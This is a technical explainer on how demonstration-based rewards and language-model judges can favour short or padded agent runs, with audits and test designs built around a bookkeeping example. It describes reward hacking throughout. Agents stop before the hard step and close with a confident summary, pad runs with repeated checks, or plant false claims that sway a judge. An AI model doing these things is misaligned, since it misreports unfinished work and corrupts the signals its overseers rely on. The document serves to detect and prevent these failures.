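| Log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with the positive reward always continued until the time limit. In GoToDoor, agents with the absorbing-state reward succeeded about as often as they would have by opening a door at random, as the objection predicts.

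Other parts of the table are less conclusive. Each figure comes from 60 runs by three trained agents, so 0.93 and 0.97 in GoToDoor differ by about two runs. The absorbing-state agents also did worse in DoorKey, where a run cannot end in failure, so multiple endings cannot explain all of their difficulty. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of Kostrikov and colleagues' method for this comparison. It learned slowly, and they suspect the cause was an unstable terminal reward.

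A language-model agent that can declare success at any step is in a similar position. The short, complete and padded bookkeeping runs all end with a closing message, so they all enter the same absorbing state. The problem may be even worse than in the grid worlds, because the agent can end the run without first walking to the wrong door. But this is an inference from the argument, since Jena and colleagues disabled the grid worlds' own "done" action to study endings that the environment imposes.

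### When the log-odds reward causes early endings

Jena and colleagues recommend the log-odds reward because it can be positive or negative. Their argument again assumes a perfect discriminator, which now gives a reward of R for the expert's action and −R for any other. If an agent goes in circles, the penalties for its wrong actions cancel the rewards for its right ones. If it ends the run with a wrong action, it receives −R instead of the R it would have received for the expert's action. Following the expert to the end therefore always gives the highest total reward.

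Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that agents with this reward can end their runs too early. At the start of training, the agent acts so unlike the expert that the discriminator easily identifies its steps, so D is well below 0.5 and nearly every step earns a negative reward. Ending the run avoids more negative rewards, and agents often learn to end runs early before they learn to imitate the expert.

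These findings are compatible. Jena and colleagues show that the expert's behaviour earns the most reward, but an agent benefits only if it can behave like the expert. Otherwise, the value of continuing depends on the steps the agent would actually take. The expert runs in their experiments were short and plentiful, which probably helped the agents become competent before they settled into ending runs early.

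The bookkeeping agent faces the same problem at step 6. Suppose D is 0.6 for each of the last three steps when the agent traces the payment and 0.2 when it fails. Success then adds 1.2 to the total reward, and failure subtracts 4.2. If the closing message looks the same everywhere and earns zero, the agent needs a 77% chance of success for trying to be worthwhile. Its actual chance is 40%, so it learns to stop after step 5.

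A better discriminator might learn that an accountant would never close the job with a payment unmatched. If it gave such a closing message a D of 0.05, the penalty for stopping after step 5 would be 2.9. But a failed attempt also ends with the payment unmatched and receives the same penalty, so the break-even chance falls only to 50%, which is still too high for this agent. Admitting the failure in the closing message may not help, because if the accountants always traced their payments, the demonstrations contain no such admission.

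An average log-odds below zero across the agent's steps is a warning sign, because a typical extra step then lowers the agent's total. The developer can compute this average separately for the steps after the hard point, where a low value matters most.

### Testing the training code for a preference about length

The bias depends on details of the code, so an algorithm's name isn't enough to tell whether it will favour short or long runs. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small diagnostic tasks that includes a pair called EarlyTerm. In both tasks, the agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or move to a third state that ends the run. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should continue, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the run as soon as it can. The learning algorithm receives only demonstrations from an expert who maximises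 these rewards, not the rewards themselves.

Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, so they had a survival bias. The third did the opposite. A developer who tested any of them on only one task could have concluded that it worked perfectly or that it had learned nothing, depending on the task.

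They also tested a method that learns from comparisons between pieces of behaviour instead of demonstrations. Its performance ranged from expert to random, depending on how the reward was initialised. The code compared only segments of equal length and ignored whether a segment ended the run. In this task, all segments of the same length have equal true reward, so the comparisons contained no information about whether ending was good. A team that trains a judge on excerpts of equal length could create the same problem.

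One of the three implementations came from imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms. Its documentation warns against evaluating learned rewards in tasks where the length of a run can vary, because the rule for ending a run reveals something about the reward. In CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole, the run ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance it. In MountainCar, the run ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant negative reward is enough to teach the agent to get there. An algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning only the sign of the reward.

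According to the documentation, an absorbing state does not stop this leak and only lets every algorithm exploit it equally well. The library therefore raises an error by default if a user tries to train GAIL or a related method on tasks of variable length. Users can override the error, which is acceptable according to the documentation when the ending rule is trivial compared with the task. For example, a robot might have to solve a Rubik's cube, with the run ending if it falls over. Users who override the error should disclose that the ending rule helped.

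The library recommends fixed-length tasks and notes that most others are easy to convert. If the agent decides when to stop, one way to convert the task would be to keep scoring its work afterwards. For example, each bookkeeping run could count as 20 steps, with the discriminator scoring the ledger as the agent left it at every step remaining after the stop action. The training code would extend the accountants' runs in the same way. Unlike Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state, these added steps preserve the difference between a finished ledger and an unfinished one.

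Suppose the discriminator gives an unfinished ledger a D of 0.2 and a finished one 0.6, and scores the last three working steps as before. Stopping after step 5 now subtracts 20.8 over the remaining 15 steps. Trying and failing subtracts the same amount, while succeeding adds 6.1, so the break-even chance of success falls from 77% to zero.

This calculation depends on the discriminator detecting unfinished work from the ledger, which may be as hard as judging the task itself. The agent can also still gain by padding the run if its repeated checks look like an accountant's. Fifteen repeated checks, each with a D of 0.6, would give as much reward as tracing the payment, with no risk of failure. The discriminator therefore needs enough of the run as input to detect a repeated check, and it must learn that accountants rarely make one.

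### Averaging rewards over the length of an answer

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which trains a model on an expert's written reasoning. Its discriminator gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a value D, which the code converts to a log-odds reward. An answer's score is the average reward over its tokens.

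Three versions of the learned reward differ in which tokens they score. The dense version scores every token, and the interval version scores every fifteenth. The sparse version scores only the last token, which the discriminator reads with the whole answer as context. Each version was used to train Qwen2.5-7B and tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 85.8% of the problems with the sparse version, 78.8% with the interval version and 38.4% with the dense version. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's text directly, it solved 70.1%.

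Scoring every token can work with another model. With Qwen3-4B, the dense version reached 89.6%, compared with 76.6% for supervised fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to errors in the token scores, which add noise to the reward, rather than to answer length. The dense reward from the failed run was still useful for choosing among finished answers. Drawing 16 answers to each problem from the poorly trained model and keeping the one with the highest reward raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%. A developer who tests a reward only by ranking finished answers could therefore miss that it damages the model in training.

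Averaging the token rewards removes the direct effect of length, so a longer answer no longer scores higher just because its token rewards are positive, or lower just because they are negative. This eliminates the survival and termination biases that come purely from the sign of the rewards.

It doesn't stop the agent from gaining by avoiding hard steps. The agent can still raise its average by leaving out below-average steps and adding above-average ones, as it can with the mean of the bookkeeping scores.

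In the sparse version, averaging has no effect because the code first copies the last token's reward to all the earlier tokens. If the code gave the reward only to the last token and then divided by the length, a good answer of 400 tokens would receive a quarter of the reward of an equally good one of 100, and a bad answer would be penalised less the longer it was.

Even a single score for a whole answer can depend on length if length helps the discriminator identify the expert. In R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues tried to make such superficial clues less useful. They labelled the model's own reasoning as positive whenever it reached the same answer as the expert. They also added small errors to copies of the expert's reasoning and labelled those copies as negative, so that expert-like style no longer guaranteed a good score.

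They tested the first measure with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. With ordinary labels (the expert's text as positive, the model's as negative), the trained model solved 31% of the problems. Labelling by agreement with the expert's answer raised this to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and then to 0.54 when they added the corrupted copies. With both changes, the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

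The bookkeeping company could do something similar for the months its accountants have already reconciled. It would label an agent's run as positive if the final ledger matched the accountant's, whatever the run's length, and label copies of the accountants' runs with the tracing step removed as negative. The discriminator would then have less reason to rely on length and more reason to look for the missing work. ("Checking the training data for links between length and success" explains how to measure the problem beforehand.)

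### How answer length changes during training

Cai and colleagues report that when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their method, RARO, on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, its reward and response length both rose continuously. The added length is not necessarily padding, because RARO's critic compares final answers without receiving the reasoning behind them, so it cannot reward long reasoning directly.

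The number-puzzle experiment suggests that much of the extra reasoning is useful. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with a budget of 256 tokens to 54.4% with 2,048, while supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7% with either budget. A RARO model trained with 2,048 tokens reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096. In one published example, though, the model tries 19 expressions before it finds the solution, and four of them repeat earlier attempts. One example is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that useful search and wasted steps can occur in the same answer, so we can't separate them by looking at a rising length curve.

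Cai and colleagues also removed a division by response length from the training calculation because they found it introduced bias. They excluded any response above a length threshold from the update. This does not teach the model to be brief, because an excluded response receives no penalty.

A related method trains a small model to imitate a larger one that is available only through its text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), a discriminator learns to tell the small model's responses from the large model's, and its output serves as the reward. The discriminator gives one score to the whole response, as *SODA* (2026) explains, so the reward does not accumulate with each token. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation by GPT-4o. Length can affect the scores a judge gives, so this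 result does not establish whether the small model learned to write better responses or only ones of a length that GPT-4o scores highly.

The direction of a length bias can also change during training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the learned reward depends on which of the small model's responses the discriminator trains on. If an agent's recent runs are mostly too short, the discriminator learns to associate short runs with the agent and rewards longer ones. Once the agent begins to pad its runs, the discriminator starts to reward shorter ones instead.

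Cai and colleagues observed cycling of this general kind, though they did not link it to length. Without a store of old answers, their model cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect, and training eventually collapsed. They prevented this by drawing half of the critic's examples from all earlier answers. A discriminator that starts out neutral on length may therefore become biased later, so developers should measure length bias repeatedly throughout training.

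R-AIRL, RARO and the distillation method all train a model to write a single answer. None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting a language-model agent stop before its work is complete, so the evidence about early stopping under demonstration-based rewards comes mainly from the simulated robots and grid worlds. A direct test would train copies of the same agent on the same demonstrations, using the positive, negative and log-odds rewards, then use a trusted check to count how often each copy stops before finishing.

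### Writing the reward as readable code

A developer cannot easily tell whether a neural discriminator relies on length. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by having a language model write the reward as a Python function. The language model reads expert and random runs and proposes several functions meant to give high values to states from the expert runs and low values to states from the random ones. *GRACE* scores each function on how well it separates the two groups, then has the language model revise the better ones using examples they scored wrongly. In some experiments, an agent then trains on the best function, and the agent's runs become new negative examples.

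On the BabyAI grid-world tasks, GRACE learned from eight expert runs per task, while a GAIL discriminator received 2,000. When the task was to reach a red ball among other objects, agents trained with GRACE always succeeded, compared with 35% for GAIL. GRACE did not recover the whole of another task, which involved opening a matching door. Its agents succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

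For BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert run as positive. The reward therefore measured completion, and an agent could not collect it by lingering in states that the expert only passed through. They could do this because these runs end on success, the kind of information the *imitation* documentation warns about. The bookkeeping company could do the same if its accountants always finished a job before closing it, though it could not assume that the agent's last states also showed finished jobs.

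A test of completion gives the agent little guidance before it finishes, and the agent got stuck in a task that involved opening two doors. Sapora and colleagues then asked the language model to rewrite the function so that its value rose steadily along the expert's runs, and the agent learned the task. But a rising reward can bring back survival bias if the agent receives it at every step. If the values along a run are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, finishing directly gives a total reward of 3.0, while waiting one extra step at 0.8 gives 3.8. Rewarding only the change in value, as in potential-based shaping, would remove the gain from waiting.

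If the reward is readable code, a developer can find such problems before training. In the bookkeeping example, they could check whether the function looks for the unmatched payment, counts log entries, or accepts a confident summary as proof. They could also run it on the short, complete and padded runs and trace any wrong ranking to a line of code. This probably works best when the state is compact and structured, as a ledger is. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code handles complex inputs such as raw images poorly.

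The function need only learn the distinctions that separate its positive examples from its negative ones. For tasks in an Android phone's clock app, such as setting a timer, Sapora and colleagues took their negative examples from other apps, including the calculator and calendar. A function could separate those examples perfectly by checking whether the clock app was open, without checking the timer. Their agents did learn to complete the clock tasks, so the functions evidently checked more than which app was open. For the bookkeeping agent, the negative examples should include ledgers where everything is finished except the stray payment, because only those force the function to check for it.

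## Checking the training data for links between length and success

A reward model, which is trained to score behaviour, can be biased by length even if the reward formula is neutral about it. The model learns from examples with labels such as "success" and "failure" or "expert" and "agent". If length helps predict the label, the model can rely on length instead of the work itself.

### How length comes to predict the label

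An agent that has solved its task stops, while one that is stuck often keeps trying until the software cuts it off at a limit. A reward model trained on such data learns to favor short runs.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that 707 of the 1,302 web-agent runs in AgentRewardBench went over the step limit. The dataset's human annotators had labelled 94% of those 707 runs as failures.

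| How the run ended | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the step limit | 44 | 663 | 6% |
| Agent stopped | 312 | 283 | 52% |

Errors in the labels may exaggerate the difference. An expert rechecked 30 of the better runs that the agent had ended and the annotators had labelled successful, and judged that 8 had failed. If the same share of all 312 were wrong, the success rate in the second row would fall to about 38%, still six times the rate in the first row.

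The link is stronger for some agents than for others. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) studied 40 runs from each of three agents that repair software, and counted the iterations in each run, where an iteration is roughly one step. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 iterations and its failed runs averaged 40, which is also its limit, so nearly all the failures must have reached it. OpenHands's failed runs also tended to be longer, and some reached a limit of 100, but the link was weaker. AutoCodeRover averaged only six iterations, with little difference between successes and failures. Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so small differences in these averages mean little.

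An average can also hide a link between length and success. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of messages in about 6,000 runs on programming tasks.

| Runs | Mean | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed (5,557) | 39.2 | 9 | 29 | 100 |
| Successful (491) | 39.9 | 25 | 33 | 65 |

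Successful and failed runs have almost the same mean length, but failures are more common among the shortest and longest runs. At least a quarter of the failed runs had nine messages or fewer, while no successful run had fewer than 13. A reward model could learn from this data to penalize both very short and very long runs.

Demonstrations can introduce other links. An accountant who recognizes a supplier may go straight to the right invoices without the searches a careful agent would need. A discriminator could then treat searching as a sign that a run came from the agent. A recording that ends too soon has a similar effect. If the accountants confirm the final balance in another program, step 8 never appears in their recorded runs, and an agent that performs it looks less like an expert. Some agents' successful runs lack a final check by design. AutoCodeRover, for example, stops after changing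 the code without running any tests.

People who select training data often prefer short runs. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on at most two successful runs per task, choosing those with the fewest rounds. This is a reasonable way to teach efficiency, but if a developer used runs selected this way as positive examples for a reward model, the successful runs in its training data would be shorter than successful runs usually are.

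Limits on the reward model's input length can also change the link between length and success in its training data. Pan and colleagues trained a verifier, a reward model that estimates whether a run succeeded, only on runs of up to 32,000 tokens. Judging by the token counts in the table, this limit excludes about a tenth of the successes and between a tenth and a quarter of the failures. The verifier was therefore not trained on the longest runs, though an agent trained on its scores might produce runs that long.

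Preference data for text usually has the opposite bias, towards longer answers. In the 700,000 pairs of answers used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on human preferences and found that scores rose strongly with length. If a developer trains such a model further on agent runs, it could end up with both biases. It might then favour runs with few steps and long messages, such as a bookkeeping run that stops after step 5 with a detailed summary.

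### Separating difficulty from bias

Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so long runs can have a low success rate even when continuing helps. In an invented example, the bookkeeping company has 200 labelled runs, half from a month with simple payments and half from a month with many combined payments.

| | Short runs that succeeded | Long runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy month | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
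| Hard month | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both months | 66 of 100 (66%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs succeed more often than short ones within each month but less often overall, because most long runs come from the hard month. A reward model that learned from the totals would score short runs higher. In the hard month, that would push the agent towards short runs, which succeed a third as often as long ones.

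This mistake is harmful in reinforcement learning because, once the training code has subtracted its baseline, training depends on how the reward ranks attempts at the same task. Suppose a reward scores shorter runs higher, and a developer tests it on every pair of one success and one failure that differ in length. The success scores higher in 73% of pairs when the two runs can come from different months, but in only 25% when both come from the same month. A developer who looked only at the first figure would approve a reward that usually pushes the agent toward the wrong behavior.

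The pattern within each month shows that the low success rate of long runs is no reason to reward short ones. It doesn't prove that continuing causes success, because the agent may continue when it has already found a promising lead.

### Auditing the reward model

The audit begins with a classifier that uses only a run's length to predict whether it succeeded. The developer fits it on some tasks and tests it on others. For AgentRewardBench, a simple version predicts failure for every run over the step limit and success for the rest. It is right on 975 of the 1,302 runs (75%), which seems unimpressive because predicting failure every time would be right on 73%.

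The comparison is misleading because most of the runs are failures. The simple rule identifies 70% of the failures and 88% of the successes, so it would be right 79% of the time on a set with equal numbers of each. Developers often train on such balanced sets. Pan and colleagues, for instance, used 1,318 of each. The audit should therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures.

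The classifier also needs to be flexible enough to find a link that changes direction. On the SWE-Gym runs, a logistic regression on length would probably do little better than guessing, because its predicted chance of success can only rise or only fall as runs get longer. A rule that predicts success for runs of 19 to 87 messages would have a balanced accuracy of at least 62%.

The fit is worth repeating for steps and for tokens, and separately for each agent. In Bouzenia and Pradel's data, OpenHands took more iterations when it failed but read more tokens when it succeeded. Pooling agents can create a link between length and success that doesn't exist within any single agent, since a typical successful run by RepairAgent is several times as long as a typical run by AutoCodeRover.

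Next, the developer compares the reward model with the length-only classifier on the same runs. If the classifier is 79% accurate and the reward model is 81% accurate, the reward model may have learned little beyond length. But two models with similar accuracy can be right about different runs, so the developer should also check how the reward model does on the runs the classifier gets wrong. In AgentRewardBench, these are the 44 successes over the limit and the 283 failures that the agent ended itself.

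*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests a text reward model separately on pairs in which the chosen answer is longer, which make up 58% of the test data, and pairs in which it is shorter. A model that always preferred the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A large gap in accuracy between the groups is therefore evidence of length bias, even when overall accuracy looks acceptable.

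The developer then scores the reward model on pairs of runs at the same task, one successful and one failed. This requires tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes doesn't. The 491 successful runs in SWE-Gym covered only 294 of its 2,438 tasks, so at least 88% of the tasks had no such pair. A developer may have to collect extra attempts at tasks of medium difficulty.

Some of these pairs should also match in length. If a successful and a failed run both take eight steps, the reward model cannot tell them apart by step count, so accuracy above 50% must come from something else. But matched pairs omit the most important comparison for premature stopping, because a run that ends early is usually shorter than one that finishes. The bookkeeping company would also need pairs in which a complete run should score higher than a shorter, unfinished one, and pairs in which a complete run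 should score higher than a longer, padded one. A reward model that relies on favoring longer runs, or on favoring shorter ones, will fail one of these two tests.

The last part of the audit repeats the measurements without the runs that hit a limit. If length still predicts success among the remaining runs, the limit is not the only cause of the link. If a reward model had learned only to recognize truncation in AgentRewardBench, removing the truncated runs would lower its plain accuracy from 75% to 52%, which is no better than predicting success every time. For an agent like RepairAgent, removing these runs would leave almost no failures, so the developer would first have to collect failed runs that the agent ended itself.

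### Balancing lengths within each task

The most direct fix is to give successes and failures the same distribution of lengths within each task. In the invented data, the easy month has 64 short successes and 16 short failures, so the developer would keep 16 of each. Doing the same for long runs and for the hard month leaves 88 of the 200 runs. Length then no longer predicts success within either month, but the developer has discarded more than half the training data.

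Weighting keeps all the runs but makes the rarer kind count for more. The hard month has 2 short successes and 18 short failures, so each success would have to count nine times. If one of those two success labels were wrong, the error would also count nine times. Collecting more runs of the rare kinds avoids both discarding runs and magnifying label errors, but it takes more resources.

RRM balances lengths by adding data instead of removing it. In ordinary preference data, both answers respond to the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt. If 80% of the chosen answers were longer, always picking the longer answer would be right 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore added comparisons with answers borrowed from other prompts. In these comparisons, an answer to the right prompt is always labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed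 answers are labeled a tie. A long answer wins under its own prompt but loses or ties under others, which makes length less useful for predicting the winner.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers. The average length of the chosen answers fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted share that beat GPT-4's answers rose from 41% to 63%.

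The method increased the training data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples, even after Liu and colleagues discarded most of the new comparisons that the original model already judged well. It also lowered accuracy on reasoning problems from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that superficial biases affect mathematics and code less, and that developers could use other rewards there, but this is little help to developers whose agents do such work without a checker.

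RRM would probably help less with agents. A reward model can easily detect that a run on March's invoices doesn't answer an instruction about October's, so comparing that run with one on October's invoices wouldn't train the model to check whether the unmatched payment was traced. RRM also labels every rejected answer the winner in some comparisons, on the assumption that it is still acceptable. For an agent, this would mean rewarding a run that left the payment untraced because it was about the right month.

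### Adding cut and padded expert runs

The bookkeeping company can remove steps 6 to 8 from copies of its accountants' runs and label the copies as failures. Each copy should keep the accountant's closing message, but not any mention of the traced payment. Otherwise the reward model could identify the failures by their abrupt endings. Someone also has to find the hard step in each run, which takes time and knowledge of the task.

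If every added failure is shorter than the original run, the reward model may learn that longer runs are better. Adding padded runs, such as a cut run with ten repeated checks inserted, counters this.

Even with these two kinds of failure, if the complete run takes 8 steps and the failures take 5 and 15, the reward model can learn to prefer runs of about 8 steps. Adding a failure that also takes 8 steps, such as the cut run with three repeated checks, makes length much less useful for telling success from failure. The complete runs should vary in length too. For instance, they could include months when the accountants had to trace several payments.

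When a complete run is padded, the ledger is still finished, so calling the run a failure would be false. Doing so could also teach the agent to avoid rechecking its work when a second look would catch an error. It is safer to train on a comparison that ranks the complete run slightly above its padded copy, and both above any run that leaves the payment untraced.

The evidence for these repairs is indirect, because Fanconi and colleagues tested their corrupted copies of expert reasoning only on single answers to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on cut or padded runs may have learned only to recognize edited runs, so a developer who adds them should repeat the audit on failures the agent produced itself.

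### Leaving length out of the reward's inputs

Length is easier to remove from a reward that uses a few named features. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present such a reward, PARED, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Its discriminator receives only eight hand-chosen features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. They trained separate discriminators for answers to adults and to children.

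Both discriminators' fitted weights gave extra credit for length, so the danger was visible before the language model was trained. Wiliński and colleagues then trained the model on this reward without updating the discriminators. Its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the expert answers averaged 532. By the end, the discriminators ranked the model's answers above the experts' in about 92% of comparisons. A reward that scores the agent above the expert is a warning sign, and developers can check for it throughout training.

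Updating the discriminators during training kept the answers to about 648 tokens. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Reward features | Fixed discriminators | Updated discriminators |
|---|---|---|
| With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Updating the reward made a difference of almost 28 points when length was included and less than one point when it wasn't. Removing length therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage from a fixed reward, though the two rows come from separate evaluations, so the comparison isn't exact. Updating also has drawbacks, because the developer must keep collecting new answers and the reward changes throughout training.

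Removing length from the training features can leave others that correlate with it. A helpfulness score may be higher for long answers, and the number of tool calls, the timestamps and the number of open files all increase as an agent's run continues. A missing closing message can show that the run hit a limit. Repeated actions are another clue. Bouzenia and Pradel found that 11.3% of consecutive actions in RepairAgent's failed runs were repetitions, compared with 5.3% in its successful ones. A developer can test for features that reveal length by trying to predict length from the remaining features. If the prediction is accurate, the reward can still depend on length.

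A reward model that reads the whole run has no separate length input to delete, so Shen and colleagues try to separate out the length bias during training. They train a large reward model together with a small one, and add random noise to the small model's input so that it can learn little except simple patterns such as length. The two models' combined outputs predict which answer people preferred. Because the small model accounts for much of the effect of length, training puts less pressure on the large one to learn it. They then discard the small model and keep the large one, whose scores vary less with length.

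To measure the bias, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. Scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would not remove the bias exactly. They then trained the reward model further, penalising any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Accuracy improved on pairs in which the shorter answer was better, but overall accuracy fell slightly.

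For agents, removing all correlation with length could damage a sound reward. In the invented bookkeeping data, even a perfect reward would give long runs a lower average score, because most of them come from the hard month. Forcing that correlation to zero would make the reward model raise the scores of long runs or lower those of short ones, regardless of the state of the ledger. Applying the penalty within each month would avoid this, but a sound reward would still correlate with length, because a complete run needs more steps than one that skips the stray payment. The developer should therefore compare runs that leave the ledger in the same state, where extra steps should not raise the score.

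## Testing a language-model judge for length and completion errors

A developer who prompts an existing language model to score runs has no training labels to check for a correlation with length. The judge may still favour short or long runs because of biases from its earlier training. The developer can't inspect these biases, so they have to test for them by giving the judge runs whose quality is already known.

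### Shortcuts that reward early stopping or padding

To decide whether a run finished its task, a judge has to identify what the task required and find evidence that the agent did each part. It can often reach the right verdict with less work by relying on cues that usually accompany good runs. But each cue is misleading on some runs, and an agent in training can learn to produce those runs.

The agent's closing message is the easiest cue for a judge to use, and it misled Advani's judges. It can mislead a judge even when the judge reads the steps. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk that handles refunds and added an invented promise to the final reply of 50 otherwise correct runs. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no subscription appeared in the run. A judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model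 checked all six steps, found them correct, and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught all 8 replies that promised a voucher but only 1 of the 42 with other invented promises. A bookkeeping judge with this weakness might accept the short run's statement that the account is reconciled, and the reward would then give the agent no incentive to attempt step 6.

Judges may also treat visible effort as quality. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the photograph didn't show a park's name, and the correct answer said so. The judge instead chose an answer that gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59 percentage points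 lower when the more informative answer was the worse one. If a judge favors apparent detail in agent logs too, it could reward an agent for padding its log with repeated checks, or for stopping early and writing a long summary.

A judge can also take the shortcut of going along with whatever the agent did. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put one in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. Every step it took was plausible, and the judges did not notice the missing ones. They approved the run and wrote reasoning to justify it. Repeated checks are also plausible steps, so a judge can be just as lenient with a padded run.

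Sometimes the judge doesn't receive the information it needs. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent that issues a refund without checking eligibility can send the customer the same reply as an agent that checked. If a developer fits a long bookkeeping run into the judge's input by keeping only the last few steps, the judge will receive only tidy, correct checks from the padded run.

Tools can fill such gaps by letting the judge open the ledger itself. But Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that judges with tools can still defer to a false claim. The four judges they tested could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each received a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts from the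 two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and written down the correct conclusion before adopting the expert's supposed view.

The effect was about half as large when the note appeared mid-run as a message from the agent, the version an agent could write itself. A false claim of failure usually did more damage than a false claim of success, so deferring to such claims can make a judge too strict as well as too lenient.

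### Building test runs with known faults

The developer starts with complete runs that a trusted check has confirmed, then cuts and pads copies of them, as when making training data, so the correct ranking is known in advance. For the bookkeeping job, four edits cover the main errors.

| Edited run | Change to the complete run | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Remove steps 6 to 8 and end with a confident summary | Below the complete run |
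| Cut and padded | Make the same cut, then add ten repeated checks | Below the complete run, no higher than the cut run |
| Padded | Keep all eight steps and add ten repeated checks | No higher than the complete run |
| Honest stop | Make the same cut, but report the unexplained payment | Above the cut run, below the complete run |

The honest stop, in which the agent stops and admits what it couldn't do, tests whether the judge rewards that admission. If the judge scores it below the cut run, training will teach the agent to claim success instead.

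*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) provides software for such tests. The software damages a good reference in a known way and asks a judge which version is better, so nobody has to label the pairs by hand. Its `early_termination` edit cuts an agent's run at the midpoint, and its `step_pad` edit appends repeated steps. KC measures trajectory-length bias as the share of `step_pad` comparisons in which the judge prefers the longer run.

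KC defines these agent tests but reports results only for text. In the text version, a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). A developer can't infer from these results how often the same model would prefer a padded agent run.

The early_termination edit also needs adjusting for this purpose. A cut at the midpoint would end the bookkeeping run after step 4, but the developer most needs to test a run that stops just before the hard step. The developer also has to add a closing message that fits the shortened run.

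A judge that compares two runs should receive every pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever run comes first. KC's judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of the English items and 48% of the Swahili ones. A cautious developer would count a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the better run in both orders.

If training will score each run separately, the test should too, since a missing step may be easier to notice when two runs are side by side. The average scores for the cut run, a failed attempt and the complete run can then serve directly as inputs to the break-even formula.

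### Measuring length bias

Zou and colleagues define length bias as

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose the bookkeeping judge prefers the complete run to the cut run in 92% of pairs, and to the cut-and-padded run in 57%. The complete run is longer in the first comparison and shorter in the second, so the length bias is the difference, +35 percentage points. A negative value would mean the judge favours shorter runs. The developer should report both accuracies along with the difference, because a judge that is right in 55% of pairs in both comparisons has no length bias but is barely better than guessing.

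A judge's overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in the test. In one benchmark that Zou and colleagues used, the more informative answer was the worse one in only 32% of pairs, and judges scored above 65%. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to about 55%. A bookkeeping test that mostly paired complete runs with cut ones could likewise give a high score to a judge that prefers longer runs. Including as many pairs where the shorter run is better as pairs where the longer run is better avoids this.

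Equalising answer lengths reduces a language-model judge's preference for detail but does not remove it. When Zou and colleagues did this, the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between cases where the more informative answer was better and cases where it was worse fell from 59 to 45 percentage points. Comparing step counts alone will therefore not detect all of this bias.

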